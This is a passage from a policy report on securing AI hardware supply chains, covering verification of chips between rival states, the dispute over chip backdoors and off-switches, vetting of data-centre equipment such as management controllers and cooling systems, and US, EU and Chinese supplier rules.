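Petrie suggests that using a key should require several independent parties to cooperate. Suppose five organisations each hold a share, any three can sign a licence, and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.1%. But if all five keep their shares in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose them all. The device's maker would then need to be qualified as carefully as the chip's maker.

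### When two rival states must trust the same chip

A national regulator could appoint an auditor and require companies to accept the auditor's findings, but two rival states have no such authority above them. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check the other's data centres. The inspected state would worry that the checking hardware contained a hidden way to spy on it or sabotage its work, and the inspecting state would worry that the hardware produced false reports that protected its owner.

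Any company in the supply chain could have caused either problem. Scher and Thiergart name Nvidia, Intel, the foundry TSMC and the memory maker Micron as examples of companies that both states would have to trust not to have inserted a weakness. They note that an agreement between powerful states has to account for deliberate hardware backdoors, which most security planning can ignore.

Accidental flaws are a problem too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Engineers can fix some firmware after delivery, but usually not the circuits. Replacing four million H100s because of a circuit flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

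Researchers have proposed several ways round this problem.

**Open designs.** Publishing a design helps only if both states can confirm that the factory followed it. According to Baker and colleagues, matching a scanned chip to its design is an unsolved research problem. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them all at once, but this would be expensive. Scanning only the security circuits would also save time but leave the rest of the chip unchecked.

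Sampling works better against a state that wants to train a large model secretly than against theft, where one altered chip may be enough. The state would need to alter thousands of chips, so a random sample is much more likely to include one. But the sample would never include chips that the state had hidden.

**Joint inspection.** *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting chip factories to check that they build in the agreed mechanisms. Inspectors from both states could watch the same batch, pick samples together and seal the rest. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout their visits, which offers a precedent for protecting secrets at chip factories. But the most advanced foundries may be in a third country, which would have to agree to admit the inspectors.

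The state under inspection would declare what its chips had calculated, and the other state would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on separate computers, in a data centre both states trust, to see whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the data centre could be in a neutral country. Someone would still have to supply its chips, and the open-source processors that are easiest to inspect are much slower than AI accelerators.

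Baker and colleagues would avoid some of these problems by dividing control between the two states. The checking state would supply and operate the computers. The other state would control the room around them, restrict what data leaves, block radio signals and search people on their way out. Each state would then rely mainly on the part it controls. A state that hasn't done the declared work might still invent records that give matching results, and researchers have run few experiments on detecting this.

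Some safeguards would not rely on the chip. Devices on the network cables could record samples of the data passing between accelerators, and power meters could show whether the chips are doing more work than the state declared. These devices also need trustworthy suppliers, but they can be much simpler than an accelerator, and both states could examine them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably work out from the recorded data which program the accelerators ran.

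Staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work could start sooner because they need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues recommend combining these methods with the technical ones so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the rest. For rival states, starting with the non-technical methods seems better than waiting for an accelerator that both can trust.

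Off-switches raise the further problem of who controls them, which inspection can't solve. If both states must approve every licence, either can shut down the other's data centres, but if one state's approval is enough, neither can stop the other. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest letting each state license its own chips, using a small set of devices that the other state monitors. The other state would learn about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

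### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia argues that built-in controls would be a security weakness. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access, which turned out to have security flaws.

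Reber wrote this a few days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, on 31 July 2025, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. In its announcement, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, but it did not identify a specific flaw. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. An auditor could not accept a maker's denial as proof, but the regulator had not proved its allegation either.

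One answer to Nvidia's argument is that a location check doesn't have to include any way of stopping the chip. Another is that customers already have to trust the chip maker not to sign harmful firmware, since accelerators accept firmware that the maker has signed. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware could make existing accelerators require regular authorisation.

Nvidia's objection is stronger against a permanent off-switch, because the chip's owner couldn't remove the switch if somebody found a flaw. Petrie accepts that the security blocks must not let anyone stop legitimate work, leak data or alter calculations, so an auditor would have to test for these dangers too. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states would refuse to depend on chips that another state could turn off.

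Nvidia and other companies had also argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that the software could withstand an owner determined to deceive it.

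### How close these mechanisms are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Takes many people and can't be continuous |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | An owner might build equipment to fake the replies |
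| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | Resisting an owner with physical access |
| FlexHEG claims | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | New chips take years to design and to replace old ones |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D | No efficient method is provably secure |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreement on who would hold the keys |

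These are one researcher's judgements, based on published work, and secret government or company projects may be further ahead. Ansari also cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers had begun in 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread by roughly 2032 to 2034.

Ansari argues that for a treaty, it may be enough that tampering with the hardware leaves marks inspectors can find later, as with the seals used on nuclear material. The hardware wouldn't have to be impossible to break. This standard would make qualification easier, but only if inspectors can visit the chips.

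American lawmakers are focusing on location tracking, the closest of these mechanisms to practical use. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

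The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final version, according to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so the act was not yet law.

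None of the reported provisions assigns an independent body to test the tracking mechanism. If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide whether to accept the chip maker's assurance that the mechanism works or require tests by someone who tries to defeat it.

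## How should suppliers of other data-centre equipment be vetted?

An accelerator depends on other companies' equipment to manage, connect, power and cool it. A fault in that equipment could shut down or damage a data centre, and a thief could use some of it to steal a model's weights. The data-centre company usually buys this equipment, so an AI laboratory that rents space may not know who made it.

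### The management controller

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff administer the server remotely, for example by restarting it or reinstalling its software, even when the main system is off. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, the controller runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. Security software running on the server may therefore miss an intruder in the controller.

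In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in management-controller software that AMI sells to server makers. The flaw could let a remote attacker take control without a valid login, and AMI rated its severity 10 out of 10. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. CISA's alert did not identify the victims.

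An intruder in the controller could shut down the server or damage its firmware so badly that it never starts again. The intruder could also plausibly steal the model's weights by installing software that copies them while the model runs. An accelerator that properly isolates its memory would make this harder.

AMI is a sub-tier supplier, so a data-centre company may have no contract with it. When AMI fixes a flaw, the server maker usually has to adapt the fix before its customers can install it. Buying from two server makers does not help if both use AMI's software. Open-source management software also has flaws. Nvidia has released fixes for two of them in its DGX B200 AI server, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*, an article that promotes Eclypsium's products.

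### Network equipment

Switches carry data between servers, and firewalls control which traffic may pass. A broken switch could interrupt a training run, while a compromised firewall could let an intruder reach the servers that hold the weights, or let copied weights out. If a laboratory limits how fast data can leave, as the SL5 draft proposes, the device that enforces the limit becomes a safety-relevant component.

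The alert about AMI's software also covered CVE-2019-6693, a flaw caused by credentials built into FortiOS, the software in Fortinet's firewalls. The flaw's number dates from 2019, but CISA added it to the catalogue in 2025. A data-centre company that only asks whether its supplier has fixed a flaw can therefore miss the danger, because it may still be running an old version.

### Power, cooling and building controls

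A data centre has batteries to keep its servers running during an outage until its generators start. These uninterruptible power supplies often have network connections so staff can monitor them. In March 2022 American agencies warned that attackers had accessed internet-connected units, often because owners had never changed the factory passwords. An intruder might cut power to the servers or disable the batteries just before an outage.

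Cooling systems also rely on networked controllers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, reports that in October 2026 attackers raised the temperature in refrigeration equipment at hundreds of French supermarkets, forcing the shops to throw away stock. Data centres use different equipment, but an attacker who controlled their pumps or chillers could do similar harm.

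Staff would have little time to react to a cooling failure. Suppose a rack of accelerators produces 120 kilowatts of heat and its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. Warming that water by 1°C takes about 419 kilojoules, so if the loop stops removing heat from the building, the water warms by 1°C every 3.5 seconds and is 20°C hotter after about 70 seconds. Accelerators normally slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a shutdown is more likely than permanent damage, but a site still shouldn't rely on a technician arriving in time.

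Building controls include door locks, cameras and fire systems. A compromised lock could give a thief the physical access needed for a voltage attack on an accelerator, and a disabled fire alarm could endanger staff.

Data-centre companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent outages, since customers may refuse to pay for a service that stops. They have less reason to protect a tenant's weights, because the tenant and the public would bear most of the harm from a theft. Outages are often harmless to the public, but one becomes a safety problem if, for example, it stops the system that monitors a model while the model keeps running elsewhere. A laboratory should therefore put most of its effort into the requirements that the data-centre company has the least commercial reason to meet, such as protecting weights.

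### Sorting equipment into three classes

The graded approach from nuclear power could help a data-centre company decide where to focus its vetting. The table is an illustration, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Class | What failure or sabotage could do | Examples | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Expose weights, disable a safeguard or injure people | Management controllers; firewalls protecting the weights; door locks; fire systems | Assess the supplier and its critical sub-tier suppliers every year; get an independent firmware review; test every unit's security settings on delivery; supervise all maintenance |
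| Medium | Stop or damage much of the site | Cooling controllers; backup power; main network switches | Assess the supplier every three years; watch factory tests of large equipment; test the backup after installation; control remote access |
| Low | Stop one server or rack | Fans; cables; rack power strips with no network connection | Use ordinary purchasing checks; inspect on delivery; record failures |

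The class depends on how the site uses the equipment. A cooling controller belongs in the high class if it shares a network with the management controllers, because an intruder could use one to reach the other. Separating the networks would move it to the medium class, and may cost less than vetting its supplier more strictly. Purchasing staff also need to consider the whole order, because a single fan is in the low class but a bad batch of fans in 5,000 servers could stop much of the site.

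Cooling and power suppliers also need separate assessments of hardware reliability and software security. A company that has built reliable chillers for decades may know little about software security, particularly if it buys its controllers from another company. A good record for mechanical reliability isn't a reason to check a supplier's firmware less thoroughly.

### What the available standards cover

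NIST, the American standards institute, publishes SP 800-161, a general guide to vetting and overseeing technology suppliers. It advises organisations to rank suppliers by importance, assess them, put security requirements in contracts and have contractors pass those requirements down the supply chain. This resembles a nuclear purchasing programme, but the guide covers every kind of information technology, so it can't specify what a cooling controller must withstand. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-161 R1* (2026) matches NIST's controls to a private set, which helps companies that already follow another standard see where the two overlap.

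NIST's SP 800-234 is more specific. It is an overlay, which adapts a general list of security controls to one kind of system, in this case the high-performance computers used for scientific simulations and AI training. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adapts 60 controls and starts from NIST's "moderate" baseline, which is for systems whose compromise would have serious effects. The "high" baseline, for severe or catastrophic effects, seems a better match for a laboratory that expects a state to try to steal its weights. A stricter baseline may not be enough, because general standards can rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a report by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, surveys widely used standards to find where their assumptions about a system's architecture, and about where security is enforced, fail.

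Another NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and lists management controllers among the threats. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain, the staff, the building, and the controls for power and cooling to a related initiative. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

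NIST discussed some of the missing subjects at an online workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026. The announcement, *Securing AI Data Center*, says the workshop was part of an effort to develop standards. The programme included group discussions on the supply chain and on facilities, including power and cooling controls, but NIST does not appear to have published any conclusions from them. One scheduled talk was about using AI to manage a data centre's liquid cooling and energy use. A site that did this would also have to vet the AI's supplier.

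The Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. baseline, first released in January 2026, requires devices to meet conditions such as blocking a return to older firmware and, for disks, supporting encryption. Tetrel, which reviews devices for the project, says on its *Open Compute Project* page that the baseline applies to all components that support production systems, even indirectly. But the device types Semiconductor Engineering lists are servers, accelerators, network equipment and disks, so a buyer of chillers or batteries would find few requirements written for that equipment.

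Suppliers declare their own compliance with S.O.L.I.D., and according to Tetrel, reviewers check these declarations during an S.A.F.E. firmware review. If a device fails a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure for some other reason. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of exceptions as well as the declaration.

For the building itself, *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, published by the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), recommends three of the association's own standards: TL 9000 for quality management, SCS 9001 for supply-chain security and TIA-942-C for data-centre infrastructure. The association benefits when companies adopt these standards, but they do give purchasers of power and cooling equipment existing requirements to start from.

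| Document | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | Managing technology suppliers | Final; voluntary for private companies |
| NIST SP 800-234 | Security of high-performance computers | Final; voluntary for private companies |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Computing environment of AI data centres | Draft; voluntary for private companies |
| OCP S.O.L.I.D. | Servers, accelerators, network equipment and disks | Version 1.0; voluntary |
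| TIA standards | Quality, supply-chain security and data-centre infrastructure | Voluntary |
| CISA Directive 22-01 | Fixing flaws that attackers are using | Binding on US federal civilian agencies |

A voluntary standard becomes binding on a supplier if the buyer puts it in the contract. The largest cloud companies could do this with S.O.L.I.D., and a government agency could do it with NIST's controls. CISA's directive instead sets deadlines for government agencies. For the AMI flaw, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July 2025, three weeks after the listing, for agencies to follow the maker's instructions or, if no remedy was available, stop using the product. The directive set no such deadline for private data-centre companies. Some governments also ban equipment from named foreign suppliers, but a permitted supplier can still sell a product with serious flaws.

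### Maintenance

Vetting a supplier before purchase is not enough if its staff can later change the equipment without supervision. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) added no supercomputer-specific guidance to the general controls for remote maintenance or maintenance staff. Those controls still apply, but each data-centre company has to work out how to apply them to its own equipment.

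A cooling supplier may want a permanent remote connection to the chillers it supplied so it can diagnose faults quickly. WilmerHale recommends disabling such connections by default. When the supplier needs one, the operator could approve a named technician, open access to a single chiller for two hours, and record everything the technician does. Strong login checks matter because an attacker could steal the technician's password. Staff should also look for connections that bypass the site's own controls, such as a mobile modem inside a generator.

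These limits may delay some repairs. The operator can test how much it depends on outside help by cutting every supplier's connection during a planned exercise and checking that the site still runs safely. If it doesn't, an attack on a supplier or a supplier's bankruptcy could shut down the site.

**Firmware updates.** Updates for management controllers arrive separately from most other updates, so staff easily overlook them. CISA and the US National Security Agency advise checking for them monthly or quarterly, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. They also recommend limiting which computers can communicate with the controllers and restricting or blocking internet access. CISA listed the AMI flaw 106 days after its disclosure, so an operator that checked quarterly would have looked for a fix at least once before the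 listing. However, attackers may have used the flaw earlier, and the check would have helped only if the server maker had already released its version of the fix.

A supplier, or someone who has stolen its signing key, can also use an update to change every device the supplier has sold. The operator should check the signature, try the update on a few machines and then install it on the rest. It should update redundant cooling units on different days, so that a faulty update can't stop them all. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, waiting may be more dangerous than installing a poorly tested fix. Isolating the affected equipment can give staff time to test the fix.

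Spare parts protect against shortages only if they are safe to install. A management board stored for two years will have two-year-old firmware, which may contain a flaw the operator has fixed on its other boards. Staff should update the firmware before connecting the board to the main network. They should also buy spares from the maker or an authorised dealer. WilmerHale suggests qualifying alternative suppliers and planning replacements before the maker stops supporting equipment.

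Discarded disks may contain model weights, and discarded controllers may contain working passwords, so the operator should erase or destroy both and cancel the passwords. Its contract should forbid the supplier from taking a failed disk away for analysis without permission.

A visiting technician with a laptop and access to an open server can bypass many network defences. Background checks help, but an honest technician's laptop may still be infected. The operator could lend visitors a clean laptop, send an escort who understands the work, and compare the firmware before and after the visit. It should also record every panel and cable the technician disturbs. At Boeing, nobody checked the door plug after the repair because there was no such record.

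**Contracts.** WilmerHale recommends that purchase contracts require suppliers to:

- disclose where the equipment comes from and who owns the supplier
- provide lists of components
- authenticate their updates
- report flaws and security incidents.

The buyer should also keep the right to audit and test the equipment, find a substitute, and end the contract. A deadline would make the reporting duty much more useful, as the nuclear defect-reporting rule shows. For example, the contract could give the supplier two days to report a flaw that attackers are using. It could also require notice before the supplier changes a chip, a factory or the company that writes its firmware.

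These terms bind only the companies that sign them. A laboratory that rents its computing therefore needs the data-centre company to agree to get the same terms from its suppliers and to share what they report. Otherwise the server maker could promptly warn the data-centre company about a flaw without the laboratory, whose weights are at risk, being told.

### Component inventories

When somebody discloses a flaw like the one in AMI's software, the operator first has to find out which of its machines have it. Staff can do this in minutes with a software bill of materials, which lists the programs inside a product. A hardware list does the same for chips and circuit boards. Without these lists, staff have to ask each server maker and wait for a reply.

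Inventories can also reveal parts that different systems share. Two brands of cooling unit may contain the same controller, so a single flaw could stop both. WilmerHale recommends looking for such shared parts in systems that are supposed to back each other up. The firm also recommends that operators record each system's connections, suppliers and support arrangements, which would show who can still log in to equipment such as a chiller.

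*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that national governments map the data-centre components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places. Even a government that decided against moving production could use the map to see which parts are hardest to replace.

The main weakness of an inventory is that the supplier usually writes it. The supplier may not know what its own suppliers have put in a part, and a saboteur is unlikely to list a backdoor. Inventories also go out of date. According to Cyber Security News, Canada's Cyber Centre advises organisations to revise theirs whenever a system changes, but they can do so only if they learn of the change. For example, Allen-Bradley's unannounced change to its timing relay would have left buyers with an incorrect hardware list.

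Buyers can learn little about how well a component works from even a complete and accurate list. They can use it to check programs for known flaws, but not for undiscovered ones. It usually leaves out settings, so a battery unit with its factory password would be listed the same way as one with a strong password. It can also cause false alarms, because a product may contain a flawed program but never use the part with the flaw.

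The operator can check part of the list on its own by comparing the firmware on delivered machines with the versions the supplier declared, and by opening a few units to compare their circuit boards with the hardware list. It should restrict access to the finished inventory, because an attacker could use it to find every machine with a known flaw.

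## What powers do governments already have over AI hardware suppliers?

A government can stop a supplier from selling to anyone in the country, while a data-centre company that distrusts the supplier can only refuse to buy from it. Some laws exclude suppliers by name or country, usually because of who controls them. Others require a company to get approval before it sells a chip or has one made. Very few set a standard for the hardware itself, so a supplier could comply with almost all the American rules on AI hardware and still sell an accelerator with badly written firmware.

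### Laws that exclude suppliers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. The first version, in 2021, named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. The FCC has authority over electronic devices because they give off radio waves, and a 2021 law bars it from authorising anything on the list, as Quinn explains in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*. Without authorisation, a company generally can't import or sell a new model.

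Over the past year the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made devices: drones, routers, power inverters and robots. Each listing needs a finding by Congress or a national security body, so the FCC can't add a supplier just because its products often fail.

Congress has separately limited what federal agencies may buy. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act bars agencies from buying telecommunications and video equipment from the same five companies, and from hiring contractors that rely on it. A later act extends this approach to sub-tier suppliers. From December 2027, agencies may not buy electronics for critical systems if the electronics contain chips from any of three Chinese manufacturers. A server maker that wants to sell to the government will therefore need to know who made the small chips on its circuit boards.

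The Commerce Department has a wider power under a 2019 executive order. It can block or attach conditions to a technology transaction if the supplier is under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia and the transaction poses an unacceptable risk. In 2024 it used this power to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Conditions could be useful for data centres, for example by letting a Chinese company sell cooling controllers as long as an American company controls their firmware updates. But the power doesn't cover a careless supplier in Taiwan or Texas that no foreign adversary controls.

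These laws can keep out a supplier that a hostile state might use, but they do little about ordinary mistakes. AMI, whose management-controller software had the flaw rated 10 out of 10, is an American company, and none of these exclusions would have stopped a data centre from using its software.

### The proposed ban on Chinese transceivers

On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese models of optical transceivers, which convert a server's electrical signals into light for a fibre-optic cable and back. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?*, officials want to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting data centres.

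Swarztrauber, in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*, supports a ban because modern transceivers are small computers, with processors and firmware that can change after installation. Compromised firmware could therefore slow or cut the links between servers. This shows that an attack is possible, not that one has happened. Quinn accepts that the security concern is real but considers it far narrower than the rule suggests. Data theft is probably the weaker part of the case for a ban, at least where servers encrypt their traffic, because a compromised transceiver could then copy only unreadable data, although it could still cut the connection.

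Both sides cite China's large share of the market. Swarztrauber says Chinese manufacturers, chiefly Innolight and Eoptolink, supply roughly two-thirds of the world's transceivers, while Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* puts China's share of manufacturing capacity at about 56%. The figures measure different things, but either share is large enough that American data centres would struggle to replace Chinese suppliers quickly. Swarztrauber sees this as a reason to act before the dependence grows. He points to Huawei, whose equipment the United States is still removing from rural networks under a $5 billion programme.

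The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include large cloud companies, asked the FCC on 13 August not to list transceivers or their foreign makers, warning that shortages would delay data-centre construction. The research firm Counterpoint also expects American cloud companies to bear much of the cost (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Quinn adds that a ban on finished transceivers would not end American dependence on the Chinese raw materials used to make them.

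The rules now in force don't cover the largest Chinese transceiver makers. In July the FCC adopted rules, effective 13 October, that bar it from authorising devices containing certain components from companies on its Covered List. Those components include transceivers, but Innolight and the other leading Chinese vendors are not on the list. The wider ban was still a draft in late September. Officials wanted it in effect by the end of 2026, although Reuters' sources said the FCC might change or drop it.

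If the FCC follows its earlier listings, the ban may not mention China. Quinn expects it to cover any transceiver that is made outside the United States or whose content is not mostly American. The defence and homeland security departments could then temporarily approve companies that have a plan to move production to the United States. A Japanese company could need an exemption even if its firmware had been independently reviewed, while an American factory with poor firmware would not.

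### Approved and authorised chip designers

Export controls limit who can obtain advanced American technology. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are hard to enforce because a foundry may not know what a chip it manufactures can do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, found that customers might lie about a chip's performance and that a contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). A customer could also order a chip that seemed too small to need a licence, then have a packaging firm build it into a more powerful product. The bureau had earlier treated more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but chips with fewer could also exceed the performance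 limit.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip if it is made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, and meets certain transistor-count criteria, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). They can overcome this presumption if the government has approved the designer, if the designer meets the conditions for "authorised" status, or if certain foundries or approved packaging firms attest to the finished chip's characteristics.

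The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightened this system on 19 November 2026. A foundry or packaging firm now needs a licence to transfer a restricted chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, attestations no longer generally suffice if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country already under chip controls, such as China, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

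Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a phone processor and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry. Before November, an approved packaging firm might have cleared the chip by attesting to its transistor count. Now, generally, either the start-up needs the American government's approval or its manufacturer needs a licence, even though the chip is not meant for a data centre.

**Authorised status** comes from meeting set conditions. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, lists three:

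- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries in two American export groups, which consist largely of allies.
- It is not located in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, and has no ultimate parent there.
- It agrees to give the foundry specified information, which the foundry passes to the bureau.

Authorised status is temporary. After 31 December 2026, a designer will also need to have applied for approved status, and will stop being authorised 180 days after applying. A company that applies on the last day of 2026 would lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027 unless the government had approved it by then. The company therefore bears the risk of official delay, unlike in Chinese nuclear licensing, where a late decision on a renewal favours the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already moved the deadline once,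 from April, partly to give itself more time to process applications. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), published by the bureau, estimates that the extra time will add 20 approved designers.

The End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from several departments, decides whether to give a designer approved status. The government then adds approved designers to a published list.

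Before supplying an authorised designer, the foundry must carry out technical and customer checks, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The customer form covers whether the company is legitimate, whether it appears on American lists of restricted parties, and whether there are other warning signs, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. The foundry must resolve any concern the answers raise before going ahead.

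All these checks concern diversion, the risk that a restricted chip ends up with a Chinese company or another prohibited user. They don't test whether the chip calculates correctly, rejects altered firmware or protects a model's weights. A designer can qualify or fail because of where its headquarters is and who owns it, however good or poor its security record. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't be authorised, so those without approved status faced immediate disruption.

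The rule shows how much pressure a government can put on chip designers through their foundries. TSMC has reportedly held back several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checks whether the chips' designers comply. The report comes third-hand from Nikkei Asia, and TSMC has not confirmed it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes fears that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms will suffer because the rule sharply limits a quick route they used for foreign designers' chips. The bureau may still change the rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

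The same rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

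The exporter has to get information about how the data centre checks its own customers. Holland & Knight warns that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough, the government will presume the exporter knew about the prohibited use. A safety regulator could similarly treat a chip maker's refusal of an audit as a reason to withhold approval.

### An export rule that requires a test

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 accelerator, and similar or weaker chips, to China. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the product to verify its performance specifications. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the laboratory must have relevant qualifications, meet conflict-of-interest rules, and not be controlled by a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The laboratory can test a representative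 sample that it chooses from each batch.

This resembles supplier qualification more than the November rule does, since someone other than the maker has to examine the chip. But the purpose is different, because verifying performance helps the government confirm that the exporter isn't sending China a faster chip than it declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its announcement that the testing verifies "performance and security", but the rule's summary mentions only performance. Sampling suits performance checks because every unit should have the same specification.

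### Trusted suppliers of military chips

The US defence department has a closer equivalent to nuclear supplier qualification. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits "trusted suppliers" for separate steps in making a chip, such as design, fabrication, packaging and testing. Department policy calls for accredited suppliers when a military system needs a chip custom-made for the department. As with Chinese nuclear licences, accreditation for one step, such as packaging, doesn't automatically cover another, such as design.

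A trusted supplier has to maintain an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect the chip from reverse engineering and give reasonable assurance that supplies will continue. These requirements address the largest gap in dedicating an accelerator, which is tampering during manufacture.

Accreditation covers the process but not the design, so a trusted foundry could faithfully manufacture a chip whose design has a serious flaw. Most leading AI accelerators come from TSMC's ordinary commercial production, and military orders are probably too small to persuade a leading foundry to run its main production lines under accreditation rules. The programme would still give an AI regulator tested requirements to start from, especially for small components such as a separate root-of-trust chip.

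### What the government can demand as a buyer

A government can put a requirement in its own contracts without regulating the whole industry. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must address supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts, as well as tampering, theft and insider threats. The department must then apply it to contractors through its purchasing rules.

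As with Appendix B in nuclear power, the requirements would reach suppliers through contracts. The department could require an AI laboratory to obtain firmware reviews for its accelerators and to pass that requirement down to the data-centre company and the server maker. However, section 1513 mainly covers AI models and the software and data used to build them, so the department would have to specify what it expects of chips and cooling controllers.

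NSPM-11, a presidential national security memorandum from June 2026, can direct federal agencies, but unlike a statute, it can't by itself bind a chip maker that has no government contract. A later president can also withdraw it.

Laboratories that want defence contracts would have a strong reason to comply with such terms, and might find it simpler to use the same hardware for all their customers. Chip makers with plenty of commercial buyers would have less reason to comply.

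### Product standards in Europe and exclusion in China

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, including servers, network switches and accelerators. The maker must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for its support period, normally at least five years. It must also take care over the components it buys, so a server maker could not simply blame AMI for a flaw in its servers' management controllers.

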